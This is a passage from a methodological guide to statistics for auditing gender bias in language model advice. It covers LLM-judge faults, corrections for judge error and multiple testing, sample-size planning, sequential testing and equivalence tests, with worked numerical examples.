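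Using three answers per gender reduces sampling noise but leaves a lot of it. If half of a model's answers to each gender contain some piece of advice, there is a 3 percent chance that it appears in all three answers to one gender and none to the other. With 20 independent pieces of advice like this, the chance of at least one such split is 47 percent. The search went through about 5,000 questions on gender, so some of those it saved probably scored high by chance. Staab and colleagues collected new answers from the nine models, which prevents this selection from directly inflating the models' scores.

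The final results still lack a placebo baseline. More than 65 percent of the gender questions produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. If the judge wrongly found bias in 11 percent of cases, independently for each model, it would flag at least one model on about 65 percent of questions even if none were biased. The actual false positive rate may be much lower, and it could be measured by having the judge compare two sets of three answers to the same prompt.

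### Length, own-model preference and other faults

Model judges often prefer longer answers. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions that came with a better and a worse answer. When a second model roughly doubled the length of the worse answers, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate as a judge rose from 24.9 to 58.5 percent, and Mistral 7B's rose from 34.7 to 65.7 percent. Cutting the longer answers back to about their original length brought the error rates down to 24.6 and 29.9 percent. These are small models, so the exact figures may not apply to current frontier models.

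If the judge prefers longer answers, an auditor can mistake a difference in length for a difference in the quality of advice given to men and women. Suppose men get the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs and the judge prefers the longer answer 80 percent of the time. The judge will then prefer the man's answer in 56 percent of pairs and the woman's in 44 percent, even if the advice is equally good. To test for this, the auditor can lengthen some answers without changing the advice and check whether the judge still reports no material difference.

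Lai and colleagues' BiasScope system searches for other faults automatically. A model rewrites wrong answers to add a feature that might mislead the judge, such as unusual information, and the system checks whether the judge makes more errors. It also has the judge explain its mistakes and uses the explanations to find further features to try. BiasScope accepts a fault if the error rate rises at all. A harmless rewrite could pass this test by chance about half the time, so BiasScope probably reports too many faults.

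Lai and colleagues used ten of these faults to create a harder test, in which the wrong answers were only 8 percent longer than before. GPT-4o, the judge in both the OpenAI and persuasion studies, chose the wrong answer 74.7 percent of the time, while the best of five judges did so 20.4 percent of the time. These aren't typical error rates, because the test contains only cases that had already misled another model in both answer orders, but they show that running both orders doesn't protect against faults that depend on the content.

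Judges may also favour text from their own model family. This matters more when an audit ranks models by quality or bias than when it compares one model's answers to women with its answers to men, since the same model wrote both sets. Staab and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet judge the gender answers again, and its scores differed only slightly from GPT-5 mini's. If anything, GPT-5 mini gave lower bias scores, including to GPT-5, so the auditor should use a second judge to check rankings that include the first judge's own family. Two judges can still share a stereotype, for example by treating extra advice on childcare as helpful to women.

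The judge's reactions to names and pronouns are a more serious problem, because they can consistently favour one gender. The auditor can test for this by asking the judge to compare an answer with its gender-swapped copy, as in the earlier check on masking but with the gendered words left in. The two texts differ only in those words, so any preference must come from them.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

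An auditor who knows how often the judge is wrong can use a simple formula to correct the share of pairs the judge flags. Suppose a judge flags 26 percent of gender-swapped pairs and 20 percent of placebo pairs as materially different. The 20 percent includes the judge's mistakes and ordinary sampling differences between the answers. Suppose also that the judge catches 90 percent of real differences, a rate the auditor measures by planting differences in some answers.

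Let r be the share of swaps the judge flags, f the share of placebo pairs it flags, s the share of real differences it catches and π the unknown share of swaps with a real difference. The flagged swaps consist of real differences and false alarms, so

r = π × s + (1 − π) × f,

which gives

π = (r − f)/(s − f) = (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.086.

About 9 percent of the swaps therefore have a real difference, far fewer than the 26 percent the judge flagged. In 1,000 swaps, the judge would catch 77 of about 86 real differences and raise 183 false alarms. Roughly seven in ten flagged pairs would be false alarms, so the auditor shouldn't present an individual flagged pair as an example of gender bias without further tests.

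The estimate has a wide margin of error because r, f and s are themselves estimates. If they come from separate, independent pairs, the variance of π is approximately

[Var(r) + (1 − π)² × Var(f) + π² × Var(s)]/(s − f)².

The variance of each rate is rate × (1 − rate)/number of pairs. With 100 planted differences, the 95 percent confidence intervals are:

| Gender swaps | Placebo pairs | Share of real differences |
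|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 to 25% |
| 500 | 500 | 1 to 16% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 5 to 12% |

The lower end of the first interval is below zero before it is rounded up to zero, so an audit of that size can't rule out that there are no real differences. The false alarm rate adds almost as much uncertainty as the swaps do, so the auditor needs about as many placebo pairs as swaps. Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, so if the audit uses several per prompt, the auditor should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts.

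The correction assumes that the judge raises false alarms equally often on placebo pairs and on swaps without a real difference. If leftover pronouns increased the false-alarm rate on those swaps to 23 percent, the true share of swaps with a real difference would be 4.5 percent. The correction also assumes that real differences are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the judge detected only half of the real differences, the share would be 20 percent.

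The formula also assumes that every swap either has a real difference, which the judge catches 90 percent of the time, or has none. This assumption fits poorly when the judge compares single answers and gender only changes how likely some advice is. In the example with 72 and 50 percent, a perfect judge of negotiation advice would flag 50 percent of swaps and about 45 percent of placebo pairs. With a 90 percent catch rate measured on planted differences, the formula would estimate that about 11 percent of swaps have a real difference, even if every prompt had the same 22-point gap.

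Comparing batches of answers fits the formula better, because the judge can assess how often each gender gets the advice. Each swap would compare, say, 20 answers to the woman's prompt with 20 to the man's, and each placebo pair would compare two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt. The planted differences should then change the advice in only a fraction of a batch's answers, and that fraction should be about the size of the gender gap the audit needs to detect.

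## Limiting false alarms across many prompts

Suppose an auditor extends the job-offer audit to 1,000 prompts about work, money and health. Gender affects the answers to 100 of them, and the test has a 50 percent chance of detecting each effect. At the 0.05 level, the test flags 50 of the 100 prompts with a real effect and 45 of the 900 without one. Of the 95 flagged prompts, 47 percent are false alarms.

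The false positive rate is still 5 percent, because it is a share of the 900 prompts without an effect. The false discovery rate is a share of the flagged prompts, so it also depends on how common real effects are. About 91 percent of the flags would be false if gender affected only 10 of the 1,000 prompts, and about 9 percent if it affected 500. The auditor doesn't know how many real effects there are, and so can't tell from a cut-off of 0.05 how far to trust a flag.

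### Three corrections on one list of p-values

These invented p-values from eight prompts are sorted from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The middle columns give the cut-off that each correction applies at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Adjusted p-value (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.008 |
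| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | 0.056 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | 0.700 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and flags every p-value at or below the result. Here, that is only the smallest one. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the list to at most 5 percent, regardless of how the tests are related.

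Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it flags two prompts and stops at the third, whose p-value of 0.020 is above 0.05/6 (0.00833). It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer prompts, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cut-off for each p-value at 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value at or below its cut-off, then flags that one and all smaller ones. Here the fifth p-value passes (0.030 against 0.03125) and the later ones fail, so the procedure flags five prompts. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its cut-off of 0.01875.

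*Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula for the adjusted p-values in the last column. With M tests and p-values in increasing order,

q(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M/j among all ranks j ≥ i.

The third prompt gives 0.020 × 8/3 = 0.053, but the fourth gives 0.022 × 8/4 = 0.044, so both get an adjusted value of 0.044. The procedure flags every prompt whose adjusted value is 0.05 or less.

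The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5 percent. This rate is the share of flagged prompts that are false alarms, averaged over many possible audits, so the share in a single audit can be higher. If gender affects none of the prompts, every flag is false, and the procedure only ensures that at least 95 percent of such audits flag nothing.

All three corrections make real effects harder to detect. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg would find only about 4 of the 100 real effects and Bonferroni about 2, if all the effects are the same size and the test statistics follow a bell curve. With four times as many answers per prompt, Benjamini–Hochberg would find about 86 with about 4 false alarms, and Bonferroni would find about 45 with almost no false alarms. A permutation test also needs enough shuffles to produce such small p-values, which means at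 least 19,999 for a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00005.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of prompts that someone will investigate further. Holm is better if the auditor plans to publish individual prompts as examples of bias, since even one false example could do harm.

### Related tests

If the auditor samples separate answers for each prompt, the sampling noise in one test is independent of the noise in the next, so similar prompts don't necessarily produce related p-values. The real gender differences will probably be similar across those prompts, though, so ten flagged prompts about salaries may amount to one finding.

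Tests that use the same answers give correlated results. An unusually long answer, for example, can affect word counts, embedding distances and a judge's verdict. If two judges flag the same prompt from the same answers, the same sampling noise may have caused both flags, so confirming the result requires new answers.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19 percent of the simulations, compared with the 26 percent expected from six independent tests. The rate was lower because the pairs shared models, so false alarms tended to occur together. A Bonferroni correction reduced the false alarm rate to 4 percent.

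In real data on six models and 1,497 exam questions, 5 of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction, and 3 did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

Bonferroni and Holm are valid no matter how the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence among M tests, the auditor can divide 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M before applying Benjamini–Hochberg. For 1,000 tests that sum is about 7.5, which makes the procedure much stricter.

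The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together. An audit of 100 prompts with five features, four models and two judges involves 4,000 tests. At a 5% significance threshold, about 200 of them would be false alarms if no real gender differences exist. Choosing one main feature and one judge in advance reduces this to 400 tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studied how models' refusals change with cues in the prompt. It applied the Holm correction separately to groups of 24 tests, including one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent within each group, but the chance across two groups can approach 10 percent.

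Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to several models' tests together can give misleading results for individual models. Suppose model A has obvious gender effects on 80 of 100 prompts and model B has none on the same 100. If the auditor corrects all 200 tests together, A's many small p-values raise the cut-off to about 0.02, and about two of B's prompts will pass by chance. The overall false discovery rate is below 5 percent, but every flag for B is false. If readers will look at each model's list separately, the auditor should correct each list separately, as *Incoherent Values?* did.

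### Real forum questions, asked 50 times

*Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* by Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) is unusually useful for comparing flagged prompts with what chance would produce. They collected questions about education, jobs, investment and health from Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch, and wrote a male and a female version of each. One question is how to prepare for medical school at 27, with "for a woman" added in the female version. They shuffled the questions and sent each in a new conversation to four models, all now old, at temperature 1.

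They were looking for "entropy bias", a difference in how much information men and women receive. Their main measure was Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of an answer's words that are the word x. Entropy is higher when an answer uses many different words about equally often. They also used two measures of vocabulary that depend less on length, the corrected type-token ratio and the Maas index.

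For each question and model, the study collected 50 answers per gender and compared the averages with Welch's t-test. The table shows how many questions had a significant difference in entropy at the 0.05 level, calculated from the study's percentages.

| Topic | Questions | Expected by chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 79 | 4 | 9 (11%) | 6 (8%) | 5 (6%) | 2 (3%) |
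| Jobs | 129 | 6 | 40 (31%) | 11 (9%) | 8 (6%) | 6 (5%) |
| Investment | 138 | 7 | 22 (16%) | 6 (4%) | 16 (12%) | 16 (12%) |
| Health | 89 | 4 | 21 (24%) | 3 (3%) | 34 (38%) | 26 (29%) |

The study describes the 50 runs as covering a subset of the questions, but the percentages fit the full dataset. The investment percentages fit a total of 138 questions, although the study gives 137.

Nine of the 16 counts are close to chance, including all four for GPT-4 Turbo. The least likely of these under chance is GPT-3.5's count of 9 education questions. Chance would produce nine or more about 2 percent of the time, which is unremarkable among 16 counts. The other seven counts are too high to be chance, even after a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests. They include Llama 3's 38 percent on health and GPT-3.5's 31 percent on jobs. Prabhune and colleagues call significant differences rare, which describes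 these results poorly.

The comparison with chance also indicates how far to trust an individual flag. Of GPT-3.5's 40 flagged job questions, only about 6 would be false alarms even if almost none of the questions had a real gender difference. About 4 of GPT-4 Turbo's 6 flagged education questions could be false alarms.

A significant difference in entropy doesn't mean that one gender got worse advice. "You should negotiate" and "you should not negotiate" have almost the same entropy. Longer answers also usually have higher entropy. For GPT-3.5 on jobs, the share of questions with a significant difference fell from 31 percent with entropy to 25 percent with the type-token ratio and 13 percent with the Maas index, so part of the difference may have been in length. Llama 3's share on health stayed at 30 percent or more with all three measures. Refusals may have contributed, since Prabhune and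 colleagues show a health question that Llama 3 answered for a man but refused for a woman.

There was no paraphrase baseline, so the added words could also explain some of the differences. Other differences may be warranted, because the health questions covered topics such as hair loss and thyroid problems, where sex can matter.

### What the judge found in the same study

Prabhune and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which answer contained more information. It compared one pair of answers per question and model and picked a winner in 93 to 100 percent of pairs. In the repeated runs, however, only about 13 percent of the entropy tests were significant.

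Much of this gap comes from the judge's instructions, under which a longer text or more options could count as more information. Two sampled answers almost never have the same length, so the judge could nearly always pick one as more informative, and it probably would have done so even for two answers to the same prompt.

The judge preferred the man's answer in 70 to 81 percent of Llama 3's pairs, depending on the topic, and in 44 to 56 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. But the study's published procedure always put the man's answer first, so a preference for the first position would look like a preference for men. The printed instructions also mistakenly give two opposite outputs for the case where the first text has more information and none for the case where the second does. Neither fault readily explains why Llama 3's result was so much more lopsided than GPT-4 Turbo's, unless the judge relied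 more on position when comparing Llama 3's answers. Running the pairs in both orders would have shown whether it did.

The significance tests for the judge's verdicts also overstate the evidence. For GPT-3.5 on education, the judge preferred the man's answer 45 times and the woman's 32 times. The study reports a p-value of 0.05 from Fisher's test, and its odds ratio matches a calculation that treats the 45 and the 32 as coming from separate groups of 79 answers. But each verdict for one gender is a verdict against the other, so this counts the evidence twice. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.17, the probability that 77 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 45 to 32. Across all 16 combinations of topic and model, the study reports 11 p-values of 0.05 or less. With sign tests and Holm's correction, five results remain significant, those for Llama 3 on all four topics and DeepSeek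 on health.

Prabhune and colleagues also tried to remove the differences by having GPT-3.5 merge the answers for the man and the woman. The merged answer had higher entropy than both originals for 78 to 90 percent of questions. But the procedure kept rewriting until entropy rose and otherwise picked the version with the highest entropy, so this result is weak evidence that the advice improved.

### Do differences between prompts cancel out?

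Sampling noise makes some answers better for men and others for women, and these differences often cancel out. Prabhune and colleagues find this pattern and conclude that most questions show substantial gender differences. But with GPT-3.5's answers about jobs, the judge preferred the man's 60 times and the woman's 65 times, about what coin tosses would give. Real differences would matter even if they cancelled out, since a person usually asks one question and doesn't experience the average.

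Their evidence that the average difference is zero is also weak. They ran 48 tests across topics, models and measures, and one had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 2.4 expected by chance. But each test used a single run and compared all the men's answers with all the women's without pairing them by question. Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions and 0.2 between answers to the same question, and the true gender gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 between questions. A paired test on all 50 runs would then have a standard error about one eighth as large.

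To find out whether effects really vary between prompts, the auditor can compare the spread of the observed gaps with the spread that sampling noise would produce. Let d(i) be the observed gap for prompt i, v(i) the variance of that gap due to sampling noise, and τ the standard deviation of the true gaps. Then

τ² ≈ variance of the d(i) − average of the v(i).

Suppose the job-offer audit has 100 prompts, each with 50 answers per gender, and about 60 percent of answers recommend negotiating. Sampling noise alone would give the gender gaps a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points across prompts. If the observed standard deviation is 14 points, then τ, the standard deviation of the real gaps, is √(14² − 9.8²), or about 10 points. If the real gaps did not vary, the observed standard deviation would exceed about 11 points only 5 percent of the time.

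If the average gap is close to zero but τ is clearly above zero, the effects cancel out across prompts. If both are close to zero, there is little sign of either kind of gender effect.

As a check, the auditor can divide the answers to each prompt into two halves and compute the gap in each. If the effects are real, prompts that favour men in one half will tend to favour them in the other. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so the covariance between the two gaps across prompts estimates τ² directly.

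The same idea applies to a judge's verdicts. If Prabhune and colleagues had judged a second pair of new answers to each question, real differences would have made the two verdicts agree more often than chance. Suppose the man's answer wins 70 percent of the time on half of the questions and 30 percent on the other half. Two verdicts on the same question would then agree 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if every verdict were a coin toss. Detecting that gap reliably would take several hundred questions, or more pairs per question.

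A large hiring experiment found real gender gaps that cancelled out in this way. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average. But the gender gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points after adjusting for sampling error, and the gaps were spread about evenly on both sides of zero.

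When Kline and colleagues limited the false discovery rate to 5 percent, they identified only one company that discriminated by gender, a clothing retailer that favoured women. They identified 23 that discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names, even though the racial gap varied less between companies. They explain that any one company's racial gap was more credible because racial discrimination was more widespread. An auditor can therefore have good evidence that a model treats men and women differently on some prompts without knowing which ones.

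The 31 percent for Prabhune and colleagues' jobs questions is good evidence that GPT-3.5's answers to some of them differed by gender. The published percentages don't show how many of those differences favoured each gender, so we can't tell whether they cancelled out.

### More prompts or more answers

The best way to spend a fixed number of answers depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the average effect or flag individual prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Applied to a gender swap with m prompts and n answers per gender for each, his formula has the same form as the earlier one for several wordings:

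variance of the average gap = τ²/m + 2σ²/(m × n),

where σ² is the variance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows three ways to spend 4,000 answers if 60 percent of answers recommend negotiating and τ is 10 percentage points.

| Prompts | Answers per gender | Typical error of the average gap | Typical error of one prompt's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2.7 points | 7 points |
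| 200 | 10 | 1.7 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 69 points |

Spreading the answers over more prompts always improves the estimate of the average, but going from 200 prompts to 2,000 barely improves it. The auditor also needs at least two answers per gender on each prompt to separate τ from sampling noise.

If writing and checking a good prompt takes as much work as collecting c answers, the best number of answers per gender is about (σ/τ) × √c. In this example, σ is 0.49 and τ is 0.10, so the best number is about 10 per gender if a prompt takes as much work as 4 answers, and about 49 if it takes as much as 100.

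When the set of prompts is fixed, collecting more answers per prompt can still help a test detect much smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 answers per question lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models on existing benchmarks. When both models answered the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was typically more than twice as large. Wang expects averaging over sampled answers to help even more when the two models are similar. A gender swap compares a model with itself after a change of one or two words, so sampling noise is probably the larger source there too.

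Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for collecting more answers. In an example by Miller, it removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, because the model always answers "yes" if the original probability of "yes" was above one half, and "no" otherwise.

These formulas assume that prompts are independent draws, but prompts from the same template often aren't. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. In a gender audit, suppose 100 prompts consist of five versions each of 20 situations, and the gaps within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what the simple formula gives, so the 100 prompts estimate the average gap about as precisely as 33 independent ones would.

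### How many answers it takes to flag one prompt

To detect a gap of d standard deviations in one prompt, the auditor needs about

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)²/d²

answers per gender. Here z₁ is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to count as significant, and z₂ depends on the power, with a value of 0.84 for 80 percent. At the 0.05 level z₁ is 1.96, so a gap of half a standard deviation takes 63 answers per gender. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts, z₁ is 4.06 and n rises to about 192.

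| Number of prompts | Answers per gender for each prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 10 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 192 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds only about 43 answers per gender, so the correction requires fewer extra answers than its strict cut-off suggests. The size of the gap has a much larger effect on the number of answers needed. The smallest salary gap that Born and colleagues found was 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of that size in a single prompt takes about 800 answers per gender without a correction and about 2,450 with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts. For such small gaps, estimating an average over many prompts is usually more realistic.

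### Screening in two stages

Collecting 192 answers per gender for 1,000 prompts takes 384,000 answers, most of them for prompts without a real effect. The auditor can instead screen every prompt with a small sample of answers and a lenient cut-off, then collect new answers for the prompts that pass.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts have a real gap of half a standard deviation, and the auditor screens all 1,000 with 50 answers per gender and a p-value cut-off of 0.2. About 89 prompts with a real gap will pass, along with 180 without one. The auditor then collects 202 new answers per gender for each of these 269 prompts and applies a Bonferroni correction for 269 tests. This finds 80 of the 100 real gaps, as many as the single-stage design, and uses about 209,000 answers in total.

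The auditor can correct for 269 tests instead of 1,000 because the tests use new answers. If the auditor reused the answers used to select the prompts, the cut-off for 269 tests would produce about 0.17 false alarms per audit, more than three times the 0.05 that Bonferroni should allow.

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, show how many false discoveries a search can produce without such a test. They used language models to search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. None of their tasks concerned gender. When the searching model classified patterns as real without a test, between 40 percent and nearly all of its discoveries did not hold up in 100 new queries.

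Each method then used half of its queries to search for patterns and the other half to test the patterns it found, with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. The actual rate fell to around the target on average but stayed above it on some tasks. True discoveries fell by 36 percent on average for the same total number of queries.

### Sampling until something is significant

Collecting more answers and testing again after a nonsignificant result, such as a p-value of 0.08, makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests after every 10 answers per gender, up to 50, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false positive rate rises from 5 to about 14 percent. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, this would produce about 128 false alarms instead of 45. With 100 such tests per prompt, the rate is about 37 percent, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually find a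 significant result for every prompt.

Extending the sample only once does much less harm. If the auditor doubles the sample once, and only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, the false positive rate rises to about 5.8 percent. But readers can't judge the harm unless the auditor reports the rule. Adding new prompts until the average gap becomes significant also raises the false positive rate.

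The simplest solution is to fix the number of answers before starting. An auditor who may want to stop early can instead plan the tests in advance and use a stricter cut-off for each. With five equally spaced tests, a cut-off of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

If the auditor can't plan the number of tests, *e-values* allow stopping at any time. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. Madras and colleagues compare it to the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. They convert a p-value into an e-value with

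E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where the auditor chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09 from three separate batches of answers become 2.5, 5 and 1.67. The auditor multiplies them, which gives 20.8. If gender has no effect, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however many batches the auditor collects. Each batch has to consist of new answers.

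This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. A single batch would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. Testing many prompts still requires a correction. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values flags the k prompts with the largest e-values if each is at least M/(0.05 × k), where M is the number of prompts tested. To flag 50 of 1,000 prompts, each needs an e-value of at least 400. This version stays valid however the tests are related, unlike the ordinary one, so it also works when several features or judges use the same answers.

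## Deciding whether a confirmed difference is large enough to matter

Suppose a model recommends an average salary of $93,000 to men and $92,900 to women, with a standard deviation of $5,000 between answers. With 50 answers per gender, an auditor would almost never detect the $100 gap. With 20,000 per gender, the p-value would typically be close to 0.05, and with 100,000 it would be around 0.00001. The gap is still $100, and few people would negotiate differently because of it. A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap, so the auditor has to judge separately whether the gap is large enough to matter.

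### Effect sizes a reader can interpret

The clearest measure for a recommendation is the gap in percentage points. If a model advises 72 percent of men and 50 percent of women to negotiate, about 22 fewer women than men get that advice for every 100 of each who ask.

For salaries, the clearest measure is the gap in dollars. In the first experiment by Born and colleagues, stating that the user was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $2,097 to $2,720. A woman whose starting pay was lower by that amount, and who got 3 percent raises each year, would lose about $27,600 over ten years. But Born and colleagues measured advice, not what people earned. If only a tenth of the gap carried over into pay, the ten-year loss would be about $2,800.

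Cohen's d helps with planning sample sizes, but it is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how much the answers vary. A gap of $1,000 gives a d of 0.2 if the standard deviation is $5,000 and 1 if it is $1,000. Lowering the temperature could therefore raise d without changing the gap in dollars.

Embedding distances have no natural unit, so the auditor needs a baseline. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), a study of gender bias in essay feedback, resubmitted 300 unchanged essays to the models to measure how much the feedback varied by itself. An auditor can divide the between-gender distance by the within-gender distance. As in *FAIRPAIR*, the ratio can stay close to 1 even for a serious difference. For example, the 22-point gap above gives a ratio of only 1.11 if the distance counts disagreements about negotiating.

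It is also useful to compare the difference with the effect of something that clearly shouldn't matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models assess applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. When the models ranked four applications at a time, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The data are not enough to establish which effect is really larger, and a bias can do harm even if it is smaller than another fault.

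### Why effects without a direction are never zero

Many audits report the size of a difference but not its direction. The measured size will be above zero even when gender has no effect.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-question workplace survey in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. They then changed the gender in each employee's profile and repeated the survey. For each of 12 subscales, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across employees, which gives a paired effect size called d_z. They then averaged the absolute values of d_z over the subscales.

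Random variation raises some subscales and lowers others, and taking absolute values prevents these changes from cancelling out. With n employees and no gender effect, d_z has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so its average absolute value is about

√(2/(π × n)).

For 100 employees, the formula gives a noise floor of 0.08. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated the floor from repeat runs in which they changed nothing, and got about 0.09. The floor would be 0.16 with 25 employees and 0.04 with 400, so bias will appear larger in a small audit than in a large one.

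Swapping the gender changed the answers by an average of 0.17, about twice the noise floor. Twenty models exceeded 0.15 and seven were below the floor, so some models probably react to gender. But the swap moved the answers by only 0.06 standard deviations of the real employees' scores, while changing whether the person was a manager moved them by 0.49. If the 0.06 was also calculated without regard to direction, noise alone would produce roughly 0.03 of it.

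The two measures differ because d_z depends on how consistent the shift is, as well as how large it is. Suppose a gender swap lowers the recommended salary by $50 on half of the prompts and by $150 on the other half. The average change is $100 and the standard deviation is $50, so d_z is 2, which looks very large. In the survey study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z for gender, 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend reporting shifts in human standard deviations. Shifts in advice can be reported in dollars or percentage points for the same reason.

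Subtracting the floor from the measured effect doesn't give the true effect. If the true d_z is 0.15 and n is 100, the average absolute estimate is about 0.16, and subtracting the floor of 0.08 leaves only about half the true effect. Squared effects are easier to correct because noise adds a known amount to them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the measured variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. The earlier formula for τ subtracts the sampling variance for this reason.

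They also show that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds noise a second time and so requires a second correction. In a real income dataset, group differences that had appeared statistically significant no longer did after both corrections.

### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

A non-significant result doesn't show that a difference is small. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

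An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data contradict it. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless. Suppose the margin for the job-offer audit is 5 percentage points in either direction. One test checks whether the true gap is above −5 points, and another checks whether it is below +5. If both p-values are below 0.05, the auditor can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

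The table shows four invented results for the job-offer prompt. A positive gap means that the model advises men to negotiate more often.

| Answers per gender | Men advised to negotiate | Women advised to negotiate | Gap and 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 25 | 22 (6 to 38) | Yes | No |
| 50 | 31 | 29 | 4 (−12 to 20) | No | No |
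| 2,000 | 1,210 | 1,190 | 1 (−1.5 to 3.5) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 12,100 | 11,900 | 1 (0.2 to 1.8) | Yes | Yes |

In the second result, the auditor found no difference, but the true gap could be as large as 20 points. The third result shows that any gap is small. Its standard error is 1.55 points, so the estimate is (1 + 5)/1.55 = 3.9 standard errors above the lower limit and (5 − 1)/1.55 = 2.6 below the upper one. The larger of the two p-values is 0.005. In the fourth result, the difference is real but harmless by the auditor's standard.

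Showing that a gap is small requires many answers. Lakens's formula for the number per group is the earlier formula for detecting a gap, with the margin in place of the gap and different z values. For a 0.05 cut-off and 80 percent power, z₁ is now 1.645 and z₂ is 1.28. If the true gap is zero and about 60 percent of answers recommend negotiating, a margin of 5 points requires about 1,650 answers per gender, and a margin of 10 points requires about 410. With 50 per gender, the interval extends about 16 points on each side of the estimate, so it is too wide to fit within either margin.

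Averaging over many prompts makes a narrow margin more practical, but the auditor should then also report τ, because large gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the average within the margin.

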